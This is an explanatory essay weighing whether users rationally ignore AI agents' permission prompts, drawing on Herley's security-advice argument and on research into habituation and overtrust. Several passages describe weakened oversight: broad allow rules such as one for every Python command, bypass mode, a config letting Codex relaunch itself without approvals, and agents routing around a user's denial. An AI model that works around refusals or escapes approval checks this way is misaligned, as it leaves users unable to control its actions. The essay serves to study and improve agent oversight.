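# Is it rational to ignore an AI agent's permission prompts?

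## What agent permission prompts are and how people answer them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on a person's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A permission prompt is the agent's request for that person's approval before it takes a single action. Users approve nearly every prompt, often without reading it closely, and some turn the prompts off. Security researchers had seen similar behaviour long before agents existed, and in 2009 one of them, Cormac Herley, argued that people who ignore security advice are acting rationally. Whether ignoring agent prompts is also rational depends first on what a prompt shows and what a user loses by not reading it.

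### A coding session

Most of the evidence on permission prompts comes from software development. Suppose a developer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent might then run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

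The language model acts on the computer only through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "write this text to that file". A surrounding program, the harness, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, note that a session may go through hundreds of these rounds and that the agent works with the user's privileges.

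Before executing a call, the harness can pause for the user to approve or reject it. Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for commands and file edits, but not for reading and searching, because those steps change nothing. The session above would therefore produce at least three prompts, for the first test run, the edit and the second test run.

Anthropic's documentation reproduces a prompt of this kind. Under the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands) the user sees a short description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" There are four possible answers:

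- yes;
- yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands;
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place;
- no.

A user who answers no can attach a comment. The agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and continues working. If the user answers no without a comment, the agent's turn ends.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. It runs most commands inside a sandbox, which limits the files a command can write to and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI's documentation lists examples of when Codex must ask for permission, such as to leave the sandbox, use the network, or run a command outside a trusted set. The user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the whole session (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and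 colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions went outside the sandbox and would have interrupted a person under manual approval.

The prompt displays a command, which may not make clear what will happen when it runs. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, a user who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. A long command can also obscure a simple change. In one of their examples, the user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt presented a chain of shell instructions that checked whether the file existed, made the substitution and then searched the file for both words. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, of which 31 involved an approval prompt that did not tell the user enough. Some products show even less. *Reframing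 LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus, where the prompt amounts to "Allow this action?" with no context.

### Four ways of ignoring prompts

People who ignore prompts do so in four ways, which commit them to very different things.

Rubber-stamping means approving a prompt without judging the action it describes. Each approval covers a single action, so the next prompt still appears, and the user may notice something odd in it.

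Clicking "don't ask again" creates an allow rule, which lets a class of actions run without a prompt. In Claude Code, permission to edit files expires when the session ends, but permission to run a command is saved in a settings file and applies to every later session in that project. Claude Code offers the option only where the prompt can display everything the rule would allow, so a user who reads the option at least knows the rule's scope.

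Users can also write allow rules by hand, and these can be very broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows every command that starts with the word `python`, because the `:*` in the pattern matches anything that follows. Python runs whatever code it receives, and the agent can supply that code in a file or in the command itself. The code can delete a folder, read a password file, send its contents to an outside server or start any other program on the machine. No prompt appears, because the harness only checks whether the text of the command matches the pattern.

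A rule that appears to permit one tool therefore permits almost anything the user's account can do. Other safeguards of the same type do not fix this. Claude Code checks each part of a chained command separately, so the Python rule does not cover a deletion command (`rm`) added after the Python command. But Python can also delete files itself, and a filter that looks for `rm` will not catch that. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test *)` is more limited, though it still lets the agent run whatever the project's test script contains.

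Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. They also found one settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with approvals off.

Bypass mode lets an agent act without permission prompts, except for a few actions that still trigger a prompt or a refusal by default, such as commands that would delete the user's home directory. Claude Code shows a warning only the first time a user starts an interactive session in this mode, and asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Anthropic's *Permission modes* advises using the mode only in isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the host machine. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of things going wrong, 80 of which involved automatic approval, but such reports cannot show how often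 bypass mode causes problems.

### What users do

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic and covers its own product, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that people approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase, which could reflect less attentive users, better-behaved models or a different mix of people.

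Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people do push back when something engages them. This comparison is suggestive, but rejecting a plan is a normal step in drafting. The option reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. A plan also contains many choices a developer might dislike, while a prompt to run the tests contains almost none. Even a user who read every prompt carefully would reject plans more often than prompts.

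The settings files are stronger evidence of how freely users grant permission. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a Bash allow rule by hand, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that allow interpreters such as Python. If those are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with almost no limits; if they are shares of rule-writers, about half did. Either way, very broad rules are common. In addition, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

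Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly. The numbers are also becoming outdated, because recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a university survey independent of the vendor, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%), so people do seem to review actions more closely when they see more danger. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents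 wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default; respondents could pick more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that with prompts on, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their own care in self-reports, and neither survey drew a random sample. Still, the surveys suggest that the users behind the 97% vary in how they treat prompts, and that many of them ignore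 prompts selectively.

Some users also replace approval with another kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how users' behaviour in Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each action in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

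That is plausible, though Anthropic notes that experienced users may simply be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). These reasons mostly concern the quality of the agent's work, so the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users catch dangerous actions. An interruption can also come too late, because Claude Code can restore files the agent has edited but cannot undo a change to a remote database.

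### What "rational" means, and four terms for measuring risk

A choice is rational, as the term is used here, if it has the best expected result for the person making it, given beliefs that fit the evidence. The expected result is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A developer who skips reading a prompt saves a few seconds but accepts a small chance of a loss, such as a wiped folder. Skipping is rational if the time saved over many prompts is worth more than the losses that reading them would prevent. Neither one wiped folder nor a year without an accident is enough to settle whether the habit is rational.

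The definition counts only the chooser's own gains and losses. If an agent leaks customer records, much of the harm falls on the customers, so a habit that is best for the developer can still be bad overall. A choice that feels reasonable also may not meet the definition. Someone who has approved 500 harmless prompts in a row will feel safe about the next one, but a run like that is likely whether the true risk per prompt is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

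The base rate is the share of prompted actions that are in fact harmful and unwanted. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer stops. A false alarm is a prompt or a block for an action that was safe. None of these is the same as the approval rate, as an invented example with 1,000 prompts and a base rate of 1% makes clear:

| Of 1,000 prompts | User who reads | User who clicks through |
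|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful actions denied | 9 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Safe actions | 990 | 990 |
| Safe actions denied | 21 | 29 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Both users approve 97% of their prompts, the same rate Anthropic reported, but the careful user stops nine harmful actions and the other stops one. For each user, 990 of the 1,000 prompts are false alarms. If only 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, the careful user would read 999 prompts about safe actions for a chance to stop one harmful action.

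## The view that ignoring prompts is rational

This view began as an argument about ordinary computer users. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people ignore security advice such as password rules and browser warnings because following it is a greater burden than the attacks it protects them from. The usual explanations had been that users are lazy or that security tools are too hard to use. The externalities in the title are the indirect harms of internet crime, mainly the time people spend guarding against it and cleaning up after it.

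### Herley's inequality

Suppose that a fraction p of users fall victim to some attack each year, and that each victim suffers a harm H, in money or in hours. Advice that lowers a user's chance of becoming a victim by Δp saves that user Δp × H a year on average. Following the advice is worthwhile only if

cost of following the advice < Δp × H

with both sides in the same unit and over the same period. Herley's complaint is that advisers use a much weaker test and recommend anything for which Δp is above zero.

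Even perfect advice cannot lower the risk by more than p, so its benefit is at most p × H. If the burden of following the advice exceeds that, the advice does more harm than the attack. This limit makes the argument easier to apply, because it depends on how common and harmful the attack is, not on how well the advice works.

In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim wastes 10 hours clearing up. The average user therefore loses 6 minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. A precaution that takes longer than that each day wastes more of people's time than the attack does, even if it works every time. A precaution that prevents only half the cases is worth about half a second a day.

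### Passwords, web addresses and certificate warnings

Herley applied this test to three kinds of advice, including advice about passwords. Websites commonly told users to make passwords long, mix character types, avoid dictionary words, never write passwords down, never share them, change them often and never reuse them. The average user had about 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords, each used at 3.9 sites, so following the last rule alone would have required remembering almost four times as many. Doing so would protect the user only if a thief stole the password for one site, did not already have the password for a second, and knew the user's login name there, a fairly unlikely combination.

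Long, complex passwords add little if a site locks an account after a few wrong guesses, because a six-digit PIN is then enough. Most password rules also do nothing against phishing, in which a fake site tricks the user into typing the password, or against keyloggers, programs that record what the user types.

To set an upper limit on the benefit of following password rules, Herley estimated PayPal's fraud losses at $8.8 million a year across 70 million active users. That is about 13 cents per user, or one minute's pay at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The estimate is shaky because PayPal's security chief had given the fraud rate as 41 basis points (0.41%), but Herley wrote it as 0.49% and applied it to revenue. If the rate was a share of all the money PayPal handled, the losses were many times larger. Even if they were twenty times larger, they would justify only about 20 minutes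 of effort per user a year for all the password rules together.

The second kind of advice was to check web addresses for signs of phishing. When phishers used numeric addresses, advisers told people to distrust those. Phishers then switched to lookalike spellings, such as "paypal" with a numeral 1 in place of the last letter, and later to addresses that began with the real name but belonged to someone else. By then users needed to know how to interpret the parts of an address. They also needed a list of exceptions, because some banks ran their real sites under unrelated names.

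Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year. Divided among 180 million online adults, that is 33 cents each, or about 2.6 minutes at the minimum wage. Any advice that takes longer than this per year costs more than it could save, even if it works perfectly and users bear all the losses. He also calculated that if phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and each spends 10 hours sorting it out, the average user loses 2.2 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Adding the money and the time together raises the limit to about five minutes a year, which doesn't change the conclusion.

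Certificate warnings were the most extreme case. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has connected to the site the user asked for, and the browser shows a warning if the certificate has expired, carries the wrong name or does not come from a recognised issuer. Almost all the warnings people saw came from legitimate sites. Phishing sites rarely triggered one, because most used no certificate and the rest used valid ones. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm, and he concluded that effectively 100% of them were false alarms. If the chance of harm is close to zero, reading the warning has almost no benefit, however little time it takes.

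However, Herley also notes that attackers went without certificates to avoid the risk of a warning. The warnings may therefore have prevented some attacks that a search for users saved by a warning would miss.

Users also bore little of the financial loss. Banks such as Wells Fargo promised full refunds, and a US rule, Regulation E, limited a customer's liability to $50 for thefts reported within two days. When the bank pays, the user loses only the time it takes to sort the problem out.

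### Average harm and the cost of attention

Herley thinks advisers misjudge this trade-off partly because they talk about the worst case. At worst, ignoring a certificate warning lets someone intercept the connection and steal the user's money, but the average result is a brief annoyance. If p is the share of users who become victims, the worst case is 1/p times as bad as the average, or about 270 times for phishing.

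The average harm already accounts for the worst case. An agent could wipe a disk, but whether that makes a prompt worth reading also depends on how likely it is to happen and how likely the user is to notice in time.

Herley also argues that advisers treat users' time as if it had no value. At twice the minimum wage, one hour from every online American was worth $2.6 billion, and one minute a day from each was worth $15.9 billion a year. Advisers don't lose this time themselves, so they keep adding demands, and Herley compares them to villagers who overgraze a common pasture.

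He draws here on *The Compliance Budget*, for which Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance falls, and they called this limited willingness the compliance budget. They recommended that companies manage it as they would a financial budget.

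In a later talk, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse added that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and that it builds up across tasks. The burdens Sasse lists include mental effort, delay and having to restart interrupted work.

A limited budget for effort makes Herley's test stricter. Once people have made all the effort they are willing to make, they can take on a new precaution only by dropping an old one, so a precaution can pass his original test and still be a mistake if it displaces something more useful. For agent prompts, the corresponding limit is an attention budget, the amount of careful review a person can do in a day. Seventeen interviews suggest that such limits exist but are too few to measure them.

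### Herley's own limits, and the replies

Herley wrote that much security advice is beneficial, that strong passwords are better than weak ones, and that people would probably follow advice that offered them a better tradeoff. He wanted advisers to measure actual harm, aim advice at the people most at risk, retire old rules and rank the rest. The paper ends with a note that it should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies. In a later interview for Microsoft's *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, he said only that it was unclear whether the benefit of strong passwords was greater or less than the burden.

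He also acknowledged that good data were scarce. For most attacks on passwords, nobody knew what share of users became victims. This gap weakens the case for the advice, but it also means that nobody can show that ignoring the advice was right.

The paper is weaker where it infers what is good for people from what they do. Herley treats users' behaviour as a judgment that following the advice isn't worth the effort, and credits them with a better sense of the risks than the experts have. But people who ignored warnings out of habit would behave the same way. The inequality can show that ignoring a warning was the better choice, but not that anyone ignored it for that reason.

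The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed the paper in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), a post on his blog Schneier on Security, and readers raised two useful objections in the comments. One argued that if people stopped learning to spot phishing, it would become more profitable and more common. Herley's loss figures come from a world where some people take precautions, so they may understate the losses if nobody did. Another reader pointed out that losses vary widely around the national average, so a breach that costs the average person a few cents a year could ruin a small business.

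Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested with real money whether people make rational security choices. Participants logged in each day to a simulated bank account holding up to $5. The researchers told them the chance of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and offered two-factor authentication, which removed 50% or 90% of the risk but required a texted code at each login. Accepting was rational if the expected saving was worth more than the time it took, valued at $4.97 an hour.

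In the first round 48% of participants chose rationally, and in the second 58% did. Tossing a coin would score 50%. The rational choice was always to decline the extra protection at the lowest risk and to accept it at the highest. In the first round, 33% chose rationally at the lowest risk and 63% at the highest, so 67% accepted the protection at the lowest risk and 63% at the highest. Comparing these two extremes shows no sign that people adjusted to the danger. However, the regression that Redmiles and colleagues ran on all first-round participants found that people accepted more often when the stated risk was higher. The second round shows the same pattern, with 46% choosing rationally at the lowest risk and 75% at the highest, which means that 54% and 75% accepted.

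This only weakly supports the idea that users are good at judging whether a security measure is worth the effort, especially as participants knew the exact odds, which nobody facing an agent prompt does. Many of their mistakes also involved accepting protection that was not worth the effort, the opposite of what experts complain about.

The same paper supports Herley's recommendation to target advice. Redmiles and colleagues calculated that requiring two-factor authentication of 1,000 online workers would cost $275 of their time a week and save $148. Requiring it only of workers for whom the savings exceeded the cost would cost $32 and save $128. They assumed the risk levels, so the amounts are only illustrative.

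### The argument applied to agents

Herley's inequality carries over to a permission prompt if the base rate and the catch rate take the place of Δp. Reading a prompt is worthwhile only if

time spent reading < base rate × gain in catch rate × harm

The gain in catch rate is how much more likely the user is to stop a harmful action if they read the prompt than if they click through it. In the invented example with 1,000 prompts, the gain was 80 percentage points.

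The first argument for ignoring prompts is that users see so many of them. A practitioner writing on tianpan.co (2026) estimates that a coding agent or email assistant can produce dozens of approval requests per session, compared with a handful a month in a web browser. Most concern routine steps such as running tests, so probably few would cause harm if approved. If harm from agents were as rare and as minor as harm from the attack in Herley's example, a user who saw 100 prompts a day could justify spending about a hundredth of a second on each.

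Reading a permission prompt is less helpful for catching harmful actions when the command is opaque. A user who reads only `python3 setup.py` learns little about what it will do. To find out, they have to open the script, which takes minutes instead of seconds and uses up much of the time that the agent should have saved.

Refusing a request also takes effort. According to tianpan.co, it usually means doing the agent's work yourself. That is too strong for Claude Code, where the user can explain the refusal and let the agent continue, but the user still has to write the explanation and check the next attempt.

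A refusal may not prevent the harm either. Salerno and colleagues point out that after a user denies one action, an agent can look for another way to finish the task. This is often what the user wants, but not if the user objected to the purpose of the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) argues more generally that a permission interface is useful only when it changes what the agent ends up doing. If the agent reaches the same result another way, the prompt was not worth reading, even though the user spotted the problem.

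Several writers on agents have reached conclusions close to Herley's. The post on tianpan.co calls inattention to prompts "rational behavior under a flawed system design". Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that shallow review of a finished code change becomes rational, even for a reviewer who intends to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Checking the change properly involves reading every changed branch, working out the intended behaviour and running the tests, while approving it takes one click.

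A danger that only feels remote does not justify a shallow review, because the definition of rationality used so far requires the reviewer's beliefs to fit the evidence. But a code change takes much longer to check than most prompts, which makes skipping the check easier to defend.

Other researchers describe the same pressure on users without calling it rational to ignore prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of agent permission systems, finds that commercial agents demand a lot of effort from users and often offer only one alternative, a model that approves actions in their place. Zhong and colleagues write that users who let everything run accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Skipping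 review to meet a deadline can be a sound decision when the risk is small, but users who are too tired to read the prompts are not weighing the risk.

### Evidence that people check more when checking pays

If people ignore AI mistakes partly because checking takes effort, they should check more when checking is easier or when more is at stake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this prediction in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five experiments with 731 participants. Earlier studies had found that people often accept an AI's wrong answers and that explanations rarely help, and some researchers blamed fixed biases in human thinking.

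Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The study measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted. In some conditions the AI also explained its answer by showing its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10), as we would expect if people check less when checking takes more effort. A highlighted path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50), where following the path saved a lot of effort, but made no clear difference in easy and medium ones. Participants who got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted more wrong answers than those who saw it highlighted, because the list was harder to check. In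 one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group had only 15 participants.

In the fourth experiment, participants earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. Carelessness about AI output can therefore change with the reward. The results also suggest that a prompt that makes a mistake obvious would get more attention than one that displays a long command.

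The experiments do not show that people check as much as they should. Someone can check more for a larger bonus and still check far too little. In the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the AI was also wrong in one maze out of five, and participants had seen it make mistakes during training. Harmful agent actions are probably much rarer, and a user may go months without seeing one. Jarmak adds that nearly all such research predates agents that work for long periods, and that few researchers have tested whether its findings apply to them.

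### How far agent prompts resemble security advice

The certificate warning looks most like a permission prompt, since both interrupt a task and require a decision about whether to proceed, but this is also where the comparison is weakest. Herley could find no case in which a certificate warning had saved anyone, whereas some agent prompts come before actions that the user would want to stop. The accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include cases in which the user had approved a prompt that explained too little. These reports do not establish the base rate, but they show that it is above zero. The sizes of the other terms therefore matter, and reading prompts may be worthwhile where the possible harm is large.

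Ignoring advice was also safer for Herley's users than ignoring prompts is for people who use agents, because a bank can refund stolen money. A refund can't restore a deleted folder that had no backup or make a leaked password secret again. A freelancer working on a personal machine bears such losses directly. An employee may bear only part of them, which makes clicking through more attractive to the employee, though not to the employer.

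Doubling the number of prompts, with the same risk in each, doubles both the reading time and the harm prevented, so the inequality doesn't change. But more prompts strengthen the argument for ignoring them in two ways. If the extra prompts concern harmless steps, they lower the base rate. Extra prompts also use up the user's limited attention, leaving less for the prompt that matters.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is rational not to read privacy notices. It draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people direct their limited attention to where it brings the highest return. Privacy notices are long, the harm is uncertain and delayed, and the reader's decision is unlikely to change the outcome. Permission prompts are more specific and immediate than general advice. They are usually short, and the answer decides whether that action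 runs. Reading a prompt should therefore bring a higher return than reading a privacy notice, unless the command is hard to understand or the agent can get around a refusal.

Herley's confidence in users' collective judgment is also harder to extend to agents. His users had years of experience with passwords and browser warnings, and the harm from ignoring them was mostly modest. Agent users have had less time to learn, and their agents change with each new model. If most of the expected harm comes from rare, severe accidents, most users will never have seen one, so ignoring prompts will seem safer to them than it is.

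Someone who ignores advice, such as a password rule, also saves all the effort of following it. But someone who rubber-stamps a prompt still has to notice it, stop working and click, and saves only the few extra seconds that reading would take. Only those seconds count against reading in the inequality, because the interruption happens either way. This makes reading a short, clear prompt easier to justify than the total burden of prompts suggests.

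Never seeing a prompt saves more effort than clicking yes every time, so Herley's reasoning supports an allow rule for a class of actions that is almost always harmless. The rule has to be narrow, because a broad one, such as a rule for every Python command, also allows actions that are much more likely to be harmful or could do much more harm.

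## The view that ignoring prompts is habit or misplaced trust

Herley treats ignoring advice as a judgment that following it isn't worth the effort. The rival view is that people who rubber-stamp prompts have made no such judgment. Some have stopped noticing what the prompts contain, and others notice but trust the agent more than its record justifies. Both groups would probably keep clicking yes if the danger increased, while someone weighing the effort against the danger would not.

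### How habituation works

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. It differs from a habit, which is an action people have learned to perform automatically on a cue, such as pressing Enter whenever a prompt appears. In the appendices to *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain that habituation involves no action and happens without the person's awareness. The two can work together, so that a user barely sees the prompt and presses Enter anyway.

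According to the theory behind this research, the brain stores a model of a warning when someone first sees it. When something similar appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model, and if the two match, the person pays less attention. Each repetition strengthens the model and weakens the response. After a break, the model fades and some attention returns. Attention also returns if the warning looks too different to match.

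Permission prompts seem well suited to producing this effect. In Claude Code, a prompt to run the tests and a prompt to delete a folder can have the same layout and question and differ only by a line or two of text.

### Experiments with security warnings

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains with functional MRI while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling with later ones.

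The same research group then followed 15 people over five days, using brain scans and eye tracking (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). Each day participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated their severity. The images included 20 warnings that always looked the same and 20 that changed appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. Each warning appeared four times a day.

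Participants' eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, and it declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is an involuntary response of the brain, not "willful carelessness".

That may be true, but the scans can't show that paying less attention was a mistake. By the end of the week, participants had seen each unchanging warning 20 times and only had to judge its severity. Even someone using their attention as efficiently as possible would look less at a warning they had already read.

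A field experiment in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* tested whether people also make worse decisions. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Students had to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on these rules, and the researchers warned them that they could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps.

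At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate was 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than many agent users see. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7, so they apparently still cared.

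Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may instead have learned that the warnings were false alarms, because installing a risky app never had bad consequences in the experiment. Herley would consider that lesson reasonable. But both groups had the same harmless experience, and a warning's colour or movement carries no information about the risk, so people who were only weighing risk against effort should have ignored those features. Habituation is therefore the better explanation for the 21-percentage-point gap between the groups. The drop from 87% to 76% among students with changing warnings could have either cause.

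Habituation can also spread to warnings a person has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 online workers to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification showed the worker's score, and the worker had to click to continue. One security warning appeared either after the first picture (before any notifications) or after the fifteenth (when the worker had dismissed 14 notifications).

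One warning asked users to share their location and looked much like the notification. The odds of clicking through it were 2.6 times as high after the 14 notifications, or about 46% of workers instead of 25%. The increase was smaller for a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, and there was no clear change for two messages that looked quite different from the notification. To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some workers a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. Workers who saw it late responded no faster than those who saw it early.

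This result is harder to explain as a judgment that the warning wasn't worth the effort of reading. The workers had never known that warning to be a false alarm. If they had learned that pop-ups in this task were harmless, they should have become more careless about all four messages, not only those that resembled the notification.

A later paper, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), draws on two more field experiments and a brain-imaging study to argue that this carry-over can affect people who can consciously tell a warning from a notification. If the same is true of agent prompts, a user who has approved 50 test runs may click through a deletion request despite knowing that deletion is dangerous.

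### Trusting the agent too much

A user may also read a prompt and approve it without checking because the agent is usually right. Researchers call this automation complacency, and they studied it in other automated systems long before AI agents existed.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, summarise a central point of Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. One AI user they interviewed described this happening: "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

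Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. Many people use agents under these conditions, since they often delegate a task so they can do something else. Another interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that they scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

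Checking a reliable system less often is not a mistake in itself. Trust is misplaced only if the user thinks the agent is safer than it is. Someone who believes that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000, will think reading each prompt is a tenth as useful as it really is.

Users easily make such errors because they mostly see how well the agent does its work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of practitioners said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, and 57% were more willing to grant permissions if they trusted the tool or its vendor. A month of good code is reasonable evidence that the agent's next piece of code will be good, but much weaker evidence that it will never delete the wrong folder.

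### Silent defects and confident programmers

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users and ran an experiment with 36 programmers to study how people oversee AI. The interviews partly support Herley. People checked AI output more carefully when the stakes were high and less carefully when they were rushed or had little interest in the task, and some deliberately cut corners.

Others had stopped checking without realising it. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

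In the experiment, each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that the automated checks caught, and one with a silent defect that they missed. One silent defect was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could find it by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

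Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

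Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because being able to do the work without the agent seems to have helped.

These results are a problem for the view that users should simply pay more attention. If people often look at a prompt and still miss the problem, reading it helps them catch fewer problems, which strengthens the case for ignoring it under Herley's inequality. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, as Herley's account would predict.

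Misplaced trust better explains the confidence ratings. Participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a silent defect remained. Someone who had knowingly accepted a risk to save time should have been less sure.

The 79% figure, however, counts only the failures, so it makes participants look more overconfident than they were. Code with a silent defect looked correct to participants unless they found the defect. In the two-thirds of tasks without a silent defect, the agent's code was either correct or visibly broken. If participants ended up with correct code in all of those tasks, about 80% of all their solutions were right, and it was reasonable to be fairly confident each time.

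Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect (4.12 in the first round) as when they resolved it (4.30), so their confidence was a poor sign that the code was right. They judged their own effort better, rating their thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more alert. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can restore complacency.

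But the 11 tasks came from only six people. As alertness fades, performance should fall only to its usual level, and participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. Chance or differences between the groups probably explain part of the gap.

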